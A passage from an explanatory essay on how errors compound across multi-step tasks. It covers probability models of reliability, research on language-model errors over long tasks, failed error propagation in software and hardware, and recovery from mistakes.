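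These comparisons can't distinguish a longer plan from a wordier account of the same plan. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) separated the two by comparing short and long answers in which a model followed the same plan, across 25 models. The penalty for length disappeared. For most models trained to reason, extra tokens made almost no difference, and where longer answers did better, the gain came from text that checked the work. Tokens are therefore a poor unit for N. The result doesn't undermine Wu and colleagues' formula, which counts steps, but it weakens the evidence from studies that measure length in tokens.

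Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive an optimal number of steps in a different way. They treat answering as a choice among many possible answers, and argue that the error of a choice among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions the model needs to represent its input. When d = 2, error is proportional to m, so one choice among 1,000 answers has 1,000 units of error, while three successive choices among ten have a total of 30. Total error is lowest when each choice has e^(d/2) options, where e is Euler's number. For d = 2 that is about 2.7 options, so the best split of the 1,000-answer task is around seven steps, with a total of 19 units of error. Splitting it into 20 steps raises the total to 28.

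That last rise depends on using the power law where it can't hold. With more steps, each step has fewer effective options, and the formula still gives one unit of error when only one option is left, even though that choice can't go wrong. If the error is proportional to m^(2/d) − 1 instead, extra steps keep helping, though by less and less. Nadgir and colleagues found that superfluous steps hurt small models on a synthetic task with few options, so the effect may be real even if the formula doesn't explain it. On real mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths, which the researchers call suggestive but not proof. They grouped the hardest set of problems in the way that gave the clearest signal, and the most difficult group still had no clear optimum.

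### Easy steps and hard steps

Steps also differ in difficulty, and the effect depends on whether easy and hard steps occur in the same task or in different ones. Suppose half of all steps have an error rate of 0.1% and half have 10%, for a mean of 5.05%.

| Steps N | Every step at the mean rate | Easy and hard steps mixed in each task | Half the tasks all easy, half all hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 59% | 67% |
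| 50 | 7.5% | 7.0% | 48% |
| 200 | 0.003% | 0.002% | 41% |

Within one chain, unequal rates lower the product, because factors with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. The reduction is usually small. For modest error rates, the product is multiplied by about exp(−Nv/2), where v is the variance of the rates. Here v is 0.00245, which lowers the product by about 6% at 50 steps. The reduction becomes large if a few steps nearly always fail, as in Checkers Jumping.

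When error rates differ between tasks, the average success rate rises, and by much more. This is because p^N curves upwards steeply when N is large, so the average of two values of p^N is far higher than p^N at the average p. At 50 steps, the easy tasks succeed 95% of the time and the hard ones 0.5%. Nearly all the successes come from the easy half, and the mean error rate is not accurate for either half.

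A mixture like this can also make the error rate per step appear to fall as tasks get longer. Calculating a single error rate per step from the success rates in the last column gives 3.9% at ten steps, 1.5% at fifty and 0.4% at two hundred, even though no step has become easier. This is relevant to interpreting reports that AI agents have declining hazard rates.

The same averaging applies to uncertainty about a single task. Someone who thinks the per-step error rate of a 50-step task is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should forecast a 48% chance of success, which is the average of the success rates in the two cases, rather than the 7.5% they would get by using the average error rate.

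### Chains without end

Error rates can also fall during a task, for instance as a worker gets used to it. If they fall fast enough, even an endless chain of steps has some chance of containing no error. Let e₁, e₂, e₃, … be the error rates of successive steps, each below one and each given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that no step ever fails is above zero if and only if the sum e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … is finite.

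The proof again uses the losses. Each loss, −ln(1 − e), is at least e, so if the sum of the error rates is infinite, the total loss is infinite and the chance of success falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the rates must eventually stay below one half. From then on each loss is less than 2e, so the total loss is finite and the chance of success stays above zero.

Falling error rates therefore don't guarantee that the chance of success stays above zero as steps are added. With error rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of getting through N steps is 1/(N + 1), which is about 1% after 100 steps and tends to zero. With error rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance is 50.5% after 100 steps and never falls below 50%. If the error rate is constant, however small, the sum of the rates over all steps is infinite, so the chance of success tends to zero.

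### Key tokens

In text from a language model, most tokens may be almost impossible to get wrong. Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that errors gather at "key tokens", which make up 5 to 10% of a text. These are the points at which the model commits itself to a fact or a logical move. For a text of n tokens, k of them key, they write

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

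where e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non the much lower rate elsewhere. They argue that k grows more slowly than n and that e_non approaches zero as context builds up, so that long texts are far more reliable than a constant error rate per token would allow.

Having two rates doesn't achieve this by itself. If key tokens are a fixed share of the text and both rates are constant, the formula is the ordinary product rule with an averaged rate, and accuracy still falls exponentially with n. The slower decline has to come from the growth of k. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 100 key tokens with a 1% error rate and no errors elsewhere, which makes it right 37% of the time. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the forecast depends almost entirely on what k does:

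| Growth of k | Key tokens at n = 10,000 | Chance that the text is right |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| With the square root of n | 316 | 4% |
| With the logarithm of n | 133 | 26% |
| No further growth | 100 | 37% |

Even in the last case, the other tokens have to be nearly perfect. An error rate of one in 10,000 among them would cut the 37% to 14%, and accuracy would keep falling exponentially as texts get longer. Accuracy can level off above zero only if the error rates of all the tokens add up to a finite sum. Logarithmic growth doesn't meet that condition, so accuracy still falls toward zero, though slowly.

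Arbuzov and colleagues support their model with measurements that other researchers made for other purposes. About 9% of tokens become much easier to predict when a model is given distant context. In Llama-3 models, over 96% of attention (the weight a model gives to earlier tokens) falls on 1,000 tokens out of 100,000. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. These results suggest that tokens matter unequally, but they don't give e_key or e_non. They also don't show how many tokens in a text would spoil it if they were wrong, since an error in a token that depends on distant context need not be fatal.

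Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows slowly, arguing that even a book draws on a bounded number of critical facts. That is plausible for a text that elaborates one idea, but less so for a long proof or program, where new material keeps requiring new decisions. Their figure of 5 to 10% is a share of the text, and if that share holds at every length, k grows in proportion to n.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

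People who forecast events also choose their own steps, and that choice can produce almost any answer. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put his overall chance at 2%, which works out to an average of 52% per stage. Trump won it the next year. In *the multiple stage fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate the general mistake of listing many stages that must all happen, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying.

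If every stage gets 90%, the product is 53% for six stages, 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty, even though 90% sounds generous for each one. By the equation for the accuracy each step needs, a claim with a true probability of 75% has stages that average 97.2% when it is divided into ten, and 99.7% when it is divided into a hundred. Finer divisions require higher numbers, and people who have learned to distrust their own confidence hesitate to write them down. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that anyone who refuses to use such high numbers can "drive the apparent probability of anything down" to zero. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. The entry points out that this required about 80% for winning enough delegates and then 90% for surviving the convention, figures that might have looked overconfident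 without a market behind them.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, that forecasters multiply the wrong probabilities. The chain rule uses the chance of passing each stage given that all earlier stages were passed, and passing those is evidence about the later ones. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 99% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 50% chance. At the outset, the chance of passing any given stage is 74.5%, and multiplying six of those gives 17%. The true chance of passing all six is 48%, because a candidate who has passed five is almost certainly strong and has a 97% chance at the sixth. The earlier calculation for easy and hard tasks works the same way, except that the unknown there is the error rate rather than the candidate's strength.

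Multiplying the stages' probabilities is still sound if each one is conditional on passing the earlier stages and every stage is necessary. If Trump could have skipped one of Silver's stages and still won, that stage didn't belong in the product.

As *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out, a forecaster can make the opposite mistake and overstate an event's chances by listing many routes to it instead of many stages. Twenty independent routes with a 10% chance each give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance of each is 1%, the combined chance is 18%.

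## What if one error makes another more or less likely?

The candidate who might be strong or weak had a better chance of passing all six stages than the product of the separate chances, because the stages depended on each other. Dependence can also lower the chance of getting through every step, but the error rates alone limit how far it can raise or lower that chance.

### The best and worst cases

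Suppose each of N steps goes wrong in a fraction e of all runs, and we don't know which errors occur together. The chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing, which is Ne. And the whole run can't be right more often than any single step is. Therefore

max(0, 1 − Ne) ≤ P(all N steps right) ≤ 1 − e.

With 50 steps and a 1% error rate at each step, the chance of completing the whole task without an error is 60.5% if errors are independent, but it can be anywhere from 50% to 99% if they are not. The chance is higher when errors tend to occur in the same attempt. Suppose a hundred clerks each copy a sheet of 50 figures and together get 1% of the figures wrong, which makes 50 mistakes. If the mistakes fall on 50 different sheets, half the sheets are perfect. If one clerk copies from the wrong page and makes all 50, the other 99 sheets are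 perfect. Independent mistakes land at random, so some sheets get two or three and about 60 get none.

| Steps N (e = 1%) | Worst case | Independent errors | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 364 | 0% | 2.6% | 99% |

Independence is much closer to the worst case than to the best. When Ne is small, independent errors give almost the same chance of success as the worst case, because exp(−Ne) is then nearly 1 − Ne. For the 364-node tree to be right 90% of the time, the required error rate only tightens from one in 3,450 to one in 3,640 if errors may depend on each other in any way. Dropping the assumption of independence therefore makes little difference at high reliability. It makes more difference for a 50% target, where the required rate tightens from one in 525 to one in 728.

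The worst case occurs only if no run ever contains more than one error. A worker who becomes extremely careful after one slip might come close to this. Causes that make errors occur together are easier to think of, such as an ambiguous instruction or a hard problem.

### When steps share a weakness

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how strongly errors cluster when one AI agent hands its work to another. In 18,000 trials, they paired two copies of Mistral Small 24B or replaced one copy with something else. When at least one of the two identical copies failed, both failed 90% of the time. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, and choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference.

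For two steps, the chance that both are right is exactly the product of their accuracies plus their covariance, which measures how far they succeed and fail together. The chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates plus the same covariance. In an illustration, Bhardwaj and colleagues put the success rate of copies of an agent at 61%. With a 90% overlap, two copies would both succeed about 59% of the time, compared with 37% if they were independent, and both fail about 37% of the time, compared with 15%. Multiplying accuracies therefore underestimates how often a chain of similar agents succeeds, and multiplying error rates overestimates how much one agent helps as a backup for another.

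Measuring how often pairs of steps succeed together narrows the possible success rates for the whole task, but doesn't determine the exact rate. If all we know is that three steps are each right 60% of the time, all three could be right together between 0% and 60% of the time. If every pair is right together 46.5% of the time, the range shrinks to between 33.0% and 46.5%, which excludes the product rule's 21.6%. A standard statistical model in which one common factor explains the dependence gives 39.2%. But a different pattern of errors with exactly the same results for single steps and pairs gives 33.0%, so if the model were wrong in this way, more data on pairs would not show it.

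### Errors that cause more errors

Errors also cluster when one leads to another. Suppose a worker with a 1% error rate loses concentration after a first mistake and gets half of all later steps wrong. The chance of completing 50 steps without an error is still 60.5%, because the lapse comes only after a first mistake. If any single error ruins the whole task, the extra mistakes don't change the chance of success.

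Mistakes caused by earlier mistakes do distort the measured error rate. Counting this worker's mistakes over all steps of all runs gives an average error rate of 11.3%, and the product rule with that rate gives a 0.25% chance of a perfect run. The correct rate to use is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Clustering left more of the clerks' sheets perfect because the total number of mistakes was fixed. Here the hazard rate is fixed, so the extra mistakes only fall on sheets that already contain one.

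*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that when language models wrote out their reasoning, an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. The paper's upper limit on the chance of an error-free chain holds however strong this effect is.

Breeding matters a great deal once errors can be repaired. Suppose a checker goes over the finished work and fixes each mistake with a 90% chance. If the worker's errors are independent, the result is right 95% of the time. If the worker loses concentration as described, it is right only 72% of the time, since a run that goes wrong now tends to contain many mistakes and the checker has to find them all. (Safety engineers have their own scale for how much one human error raises the chance of the next.)

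### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how errors lead to further errors in language models. Their formula for horizon length assumed a constant error rate, and their experiments, published in September 2025, tested that assumption.

The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred common five-letter words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and reported the new total. The prompt contained all the knowledge the model needed and the sequence of words provided the plan, so the task tested only execution.

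All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these, so the individual operations weren't the problem. Accuracy fell slowly when models had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

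Sinha and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy, and they answer different questions. Suppose the correct totals are 57 and then 18, and a model reports 58 and then 19. Its second update is correct, because it subtracted 39 from the total it had. *Step accuracy* counts that update as right, whatever happened before. *Task accuracy* counts the whole run as failed from the first turn on. (With one word per turn, a turn is a step.)

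Both kinds of accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why step accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Two separate effects appeared:

- Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. This is a cost of long context.
- The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

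Larger models did better with long context. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped when it contained errors. This is likely because language models learn mostly by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more mistakes.

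The product rule predicts task accuracy, which self-conditioning can't lower because a run has already failed by the time it contains an error. The decline in step accuracy doesn't refute the rule either, since a model with a constant hazard rate would show the same decline if it made more mistakes after its first. The lower accuracy after a fully correct history does matter for the rule, because it means that the hazard rate rises with length. For the largest models, the rate hardly rose within 100 turns, so a constant p describes them fairly well over that range.

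Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which later steps can correct mistakes. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until they stopped making progress. They caution that judging whether a step was correct in such tasks is partly subjective.

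Asking the models to recheck their earlier totals didn't reliably help, because they made mistakes when rechecking too. Deleting older turns from the context did help, but this only works when the next step doesn't need them. Qwen3 models in thinking mode reason at length before answering. They were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning never referred back to those answers.

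Thinking also allowed far more steps in a single turn. The researchers searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six words. With it, the 2025 results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps. This rate counts only errors that survived to the final sum, because a model can correct itself while it reasons.

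### Before the first mistake

Other evidence that the hazard rate rises comes from puzzles in which a model has to rearrange a list through a series of permitted moves. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. A constant error rate that fits the first figure predicts 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50. They propose instead that the error rate starts at e₀ and grows by c with each step, which gives approximately

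P(all N steps right) = exp(−e₀N − cN(N + 1)/2).

With e₀ = 2% and c = 0.1%, this is 77% for 10 steps, 34% for 30 and 10% for 50. Guo and colleagues estimated the rates from the same sort of curve and didn't directly measure errors after a correct history, so the close fit isn't independent confirmation. Longer puzzles might also contain harder moves.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured errors after a correct history. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to raise a counter by one, add two numbers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs on each of two machines, the counter was never wrong. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, counting each run only up to its first such error.

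Self-conditioning doesn't explain the whole rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, one machine made 3 errors in 2,682 steps before the midpoint and 5 in 385 after it. Eight errors is a small sample, and the later steps were also harder. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier could only come up late, and false alarms became more common as the list of old codes grew. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model didn't miss a larger share in the second half than in the first.

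In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, errors clustered in certain runs. Five of its 20 runs failed within 25 steps and six never failed, compared with two of 20 runs at these extremes for the 8-billion-parameter model. According to Serval, this pattern still needs to be replicated.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. If each call were 99% accurate, the product rule would predict success 14% of the time. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, which corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per call. The researchers excluded another 71 runs that produced no answer. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the accuracy per call to 99.2%, but this is too harsh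 because they include runs the researchers aborted during development.

Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, but removing old turns had improved accuracy in the running-sum task. A model's record of its own work contains both the information it needs and any mistakes it has made, so whether deleting the record helps depends on the task.

### After the first mistake

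*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports that, across more than 50 models, long answers with no mistakes so far usually stayed correct. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. This comparison doesn't show whether early mistakes cause later ones or both have a shared cause, because a problem that is too hard for a model can produce both.

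To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length, researchers edited the models' partial answers in a task that replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its fixed partner. In this task, an earlier mistake never changes what the next letter should be. Adding errors still made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely, though by a smaller amount. The share of errors in the whole answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Accuracy also fell with length itself, but 95% of that decline had happened by about the 67th letter. If this also holds for answers without mistakes, the hazard rate rises early and then levels off, and the product rule applies from there on with a lower p.

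*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the earlier finding that thinking cures self-conditioning. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models a problem and a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%, and by more for some smaller models. On one set of competition problems, gpt-oss-20b fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 was almost unchanged at 88%. On another, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect.

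The two results are compatible because the Qwen3 thinking models ignored their old totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues' instructions made the models read the faulty solution closely. The latter result is a problem for systems that try to improve an answer by revising it. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote among fresh attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

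*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to repeat a wrong answer already in the conversation. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In smaller models, the damage grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Training on conversations with planted errors improved performance in such conversations by 43 to 60% compared with the same training without the errors, so the tendency isn't fixed in language models.

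A mistake can also make every later answer wrong without causing any new mistakes. In another experiment, Serval added ten to the counter in one of Qwen3-8B's own earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept correctly adding one to the wrong number, and the counter was still ten too high 20 steps later. When every later message included a reminder of the true count, the counter was right again within two steps in all 20 runs.

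## Which errors ruin the final answer, and which do not?

In Serval's experiment, the counter stayed ten too high until a message stated the true count. Nothing else in that task could correct the mistake. Many tasks have other ways to correct a mistake, and in some tasks the mistake doesn't affect the final answer. The product rule leaves out both possibilities because it assumes that every error ruins the final answer.

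An error is fatal if it makes the final answer wrong, recoverable if later work corrects it, and inconsequential if it never affects the final answer. A single node in the family's tree can produce all three kinds of error. The drive costs 90 euros (70 for fuel and 20 for tolls), and the train costs 120.

| Toll lookup returns | What happens | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | The drive comes to 95 euros and the car still wins | Inconsequential |
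| 60 | The drive comes to 130 euros and the family takes the train | Fatal |
| 2,000 | Whoever adds up the costs finds this absurd and looks up the tolls again | Recoverable |

The largest of these errors does no harm, because it is so easy to notice.

The car is 30 euros cheaper, so a single error smaller than that doesn't change the decision, but two small errors can add up. If the lookups return 85 euros for fuel and 40 for tolls, neither error alone would change the decision, but together they raise the cost of the drive to 125 euros, which does. Errors can also cancel. A toll lookup of 60 euros doesn't change the decision if the fuel lookup returns 40.

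### The chance that an error reaches the root

Let f be the chance that an error at a node makes the root's answer wrong. Each step then ruins the answer with probability e × f instead of e. If errors act separately, without combining or cancelling, the root is right with probability

P = (1 − ef)^N ≈ exp(−efN).

The product rule assumes that every error is fatal (f = 1). When error rates are small, a task of N steps in which a fraction f of errors are fatal is about as reliable as a task of fN steps in which all of them are. With f = 0.1, the 364-node tree is about as reliable as a 36-node tree in which every error is fatal. At 99% accuracy per step, its root is right 69% of the time, compared with 2.6% when f = 1. For the root to be right 90% of the time, the error rate per step can be as high as one in 345, rather than one in 3,450.

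The value of f depends on what a node does with its subanswers. A node that reports the exact total of ten prices will be wrong if one price is wrong. A node that reports the highest of ten prices will be wrong only if the error is in the top price or lifts another price above it. If wrong lookups always return prices that are too low, only one of the ten lookups, the one for the top price, can make the answer wrong.

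For yes-or-no questions, f also depends on the true answer. Suppose the family asks whether any of ten hotels has a free room, and each lookup is wrong 1% of the time. If three hotels have rooms, the family gets a wrong "no" only if those three lookups are wrong and the other seven are right, which happens about one time in a million. If no hotel has a room, one wrong lookup is enough to produce a wrong "yes", which happens 9.6% of the time. If the family instead asks whether all ten hotels have rooms, one wrong lookup can turn a true "yes" into a "no", but a wrong "yes" is very unlikely when several hotels are full.

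A node's place in the tree matters too. Suppose that an error at any node makes the node above it wrong with probability g. An error k levels below the root then gets there with probability g^k. With b branches there are b^k nodes at that level, so the effective number of steps is

1 + bg + (bg)² + … + (bg)^d.

For the 364-node tree (b = 3, d = 5) at 99% accuracy per step, this gives:

| Chance g of passing one level | Effective steps | Root accuracy |
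|---|---|---|
| 1 | 364 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 227 | 10% |
| 1/2 | 21 | 81% |
| 1/3 | 6 | 94% |
| 1/5 | 2.4 | 98% |

If bg is below 1, the effective number of steps never exceeds 1/(1 − bg), no matter how deep the tree is. It grows by one per level when bg = 1, and exponentially with depth when bg is above 1.

A drawback of a low f is that work at the bottom of the tree contributes little. With g = 1/5, getting half of the 243 leaves wrong would make the root wrong only about 4% more often. The family could skip most of that last round of splitting.

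### Errors that vanish in programs and chips

Software testers have long known that a program can contain a mistake and still give the right output. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) proposed estimating the chance of each of the three events needed for a faulty line of code to cause a failure. The program has to run the line, the line has to put a wrong value into the program's data, and the wrong value has to affect the output. In the terms used here, the first two events determine whether a step goes wrong, and f is the chance of the third.

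Voas and Miller describe how to measure the third in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*. The tester stops the program just after a chosen line, overwrites a variable with a random value and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 runs, f is about 0.3 for that variable at that line. Comparing the number of possible inputs with the number of possible outputs gives a rougher guide, because an operation that turns many inputs into few outputs tends to hide errors.

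A test that checks only outputs will also miss hidden errors. Voas and Miller advise programmers to keep operations that hide errors small and to have each part of a program return more of its internal data. In the family's tree, that means reporting "90 euros, including 20 for tolls" to the next level up, not just "the car is cheaper".

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, describe a program that should add 2 to a number and then take the remainder after division by 4, but a faulty line multiplies by 3 instead. For an input of 5, it computes 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the final answer is still correct. For an input of 4, it computes 12 instead of 6, and the final answer is 0 when it should be 2. If the program reported only whether the remainder was zero or more, its output would be correct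 for this input too.

Estimates of how often errors vanish vary widely. Jahangirova and colleagues list earlier studies, which mostly used artificial faults. The highest rate, 78%, came from a study of just 12 faults. Jahangirova and colleagues took 386 real bugs from Java projects and aimed for about 1,000 test runs of each. When they tested single methods (small units of code), almost no errors vanished. When they ran whole programs, using 132 of the bugs, 11.4% did. As in the tree, an error has more chances to vanish on a longer path, but f was still close to 0.9 for whole programs. The bugs came from a database of faults that somebody had noticed, so it may leave out the ones that vanish most often.

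In hardware, f can be much lower. Particles from space occasionally flip a bit in a processor. Designers multiply the rate of such flips, which corresponds to e, by an architectural vulnerability factor, which corresponds to f. This factor is the chance that a flip in a given part changes the program's output. It is zero for the branch predictor, which guesses what the program will do next, because a wrong guess only slows the program down. It is effectively 100% for the counter that holds the program's current position. In simulations of a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2, it averaged at most 28% for the queue of waiting instructions and 9% for the units that carry them out.

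Language models also tolerate most flipped bits. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three small models on 13 sets of tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any set. Timing made a large difference on multiple-choice questions, where the first token decides the answer. On one set, Phi's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.4% when the flip disturbed the calculation of that token, but didn't fall when the flip came later. Flips in a model's last three or four layers did more harm than flips in earlier layers, because fewer layers remained to smooth out the disturbance.

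Whether an error ruins the answer also depends on the type of output. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that some models still worked in about 60% of runs on school mathematics after eight faults. If those faults acted independently, each had at most about a 6% chance of being fatal. The faults damaged long texts much more.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A flipped bit is a far smaller disturbance than a false statement in an argument. To estimate f for reasoning, researchers look for solutions that contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians marked the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions by language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a wrong step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% for school problems to 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8% for three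 sets of competition problems.

These shares are not values of 1 − f. They give the chance of an error among right answers, while 1 − f is the chance of a right answer after an error. Converting one into the other requires the model's accuracy A. If a share h of right answers contain an error, and every wrong answer contains one, then the share of flawed solutions that end right is

hA / (hA + 1 − A).

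For h = 51.8%, this is 11% if the model solves 20% of the problems, 34% if it solves 50% and 82% if it solves 90%. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so their sample can't be used to estimate A, the share of problems the model solves.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, didn't balance their sample. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 237 solutions to very hard physics questions, and found errors in 107. Of those 107 solutions, 24 (22%) still ended with the right answer. They sorted the 24 by what became of the error:

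- In eight, the model repaired the error or made it in a line of attack that it then dropped.
- In seven, the error was in a side remark.
- In seven, it was a slip in calculation too small or too remote to change the answer.
- In two, the argument really failed and the model was lucky.

The first group contains the recoverable errors and some that didn't matter because the model abandoned the approach that contained them. In one lucky case, the question asked how many values of a certain kind lay below 14, and the model wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

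Other studies find that a larger share of flawed solutions still reach the correct answer. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had a panel of AI models examine 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The panel found defects in 877 solutions, of which 505 (58%) reached the correct answer. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of flawed solutions did. In some of these cases the model had corrected itself, and in others it had ignored the text and relied on what it already knew.

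These percentages describe whole solutions, which can contain several errors. Such a solution reaches the right answer only if none of its errors ruins it, so f for a single error is lower than the share of flawed solutions that fail. The figures also depend on the judges. Wang and colleagues didn't check their panel's descriptions against human ones, and by their averages, roughly a quarter of the defects the panel called fatal were in solutions that reached the right answer. Either the models repaired those defects or the panel misjudged them.

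Whether an error ruins the final answer depends most on what the task requires. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of olympiad problems, in which only 12.5% of the correct final answers from o1, an early reasoning model, came with fully correct reasoning. If the task had been to write a correct proof, the other 87.5% would have counted as failures.

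### Getting back on track

So far we have treated f as fixed, but in a long chain each later step may offer another chance to repair an error. Safety engineers build such chances into operating procedures, and mathematicians often repair gaps in proofs without giving up the theorem.

The simplest model of this has two states, on track and off track. A step takes the work off track with probability q. If the work is already off track, a step brings it back with probability r. Let a_n be the chance of being on track after n steps. The work is on track after the next step if it was on track and stayed there, or if it was off track and recovered:

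a_(n+1) = (1 − q)a_n + r(1 − a_n).

Setting both sides to the same value a gives a = r/(q + r). Subtracting this value from both sides shows that the remaining distance to it shrinks by a factor of 1 − q − r at each step. For work that starts on track,

a_n = r/(q + r) + (q/(q + r)) × (1 − q − r)^n.

The chance of being on track therefore approaches r/(q + r), not zero. With q = 1% and r = 20%, it settles at about 95%. An average stretch on track lasts 1/q = 100 steps and an average stretch off track lasts 1/r = 5, so the work is on track for 100 of every 105 steps. At 500 steps, the product rule would instead give 0.7%.

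| Steps (q = 1%) | No recovery | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 68.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 95.2% |

Even when the chance of recovery is only as high as the error rate, the work is on track half the time. At r = 20%, almost all the remaining failures come from errors in the last few steps, when there is too little time left to repair them.

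The model considers only the final state, so it doesn't apply to a ledger in which every line has to be right when someone writes it. It also assumes that recovery is always possible, that it is equally likely however long the work has been off track, and that a repaired error has no effect on later steps. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured violates the last assumption, because old mistakes in the record make new ones more likely.

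The long-run result is very different if some errors can't be repaired. Suppose that one error in ten is beyond repair, with q = 1% and r = 20% as before. The chance of being on track is then 59% after 500 steps and 0.8% after 5,000. The product rule applies again, with an error rate of about 0.1%. This rate is again e × f, where f is the share of errors that can't be repaired.

### Planting errors in a model's reasoning

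To measure recovery directly, researchers plant an error in a model's unfinished reasoning and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts the results into categories that closely match the three types of error. In one example, the planted error is the claim that the Golgi apparatus, which packages proteins, produces the cell's energy. A model may ignore this claim and continue reasoning correctly about mitochondria, correct it openly, or accept it and give the wrong answer.

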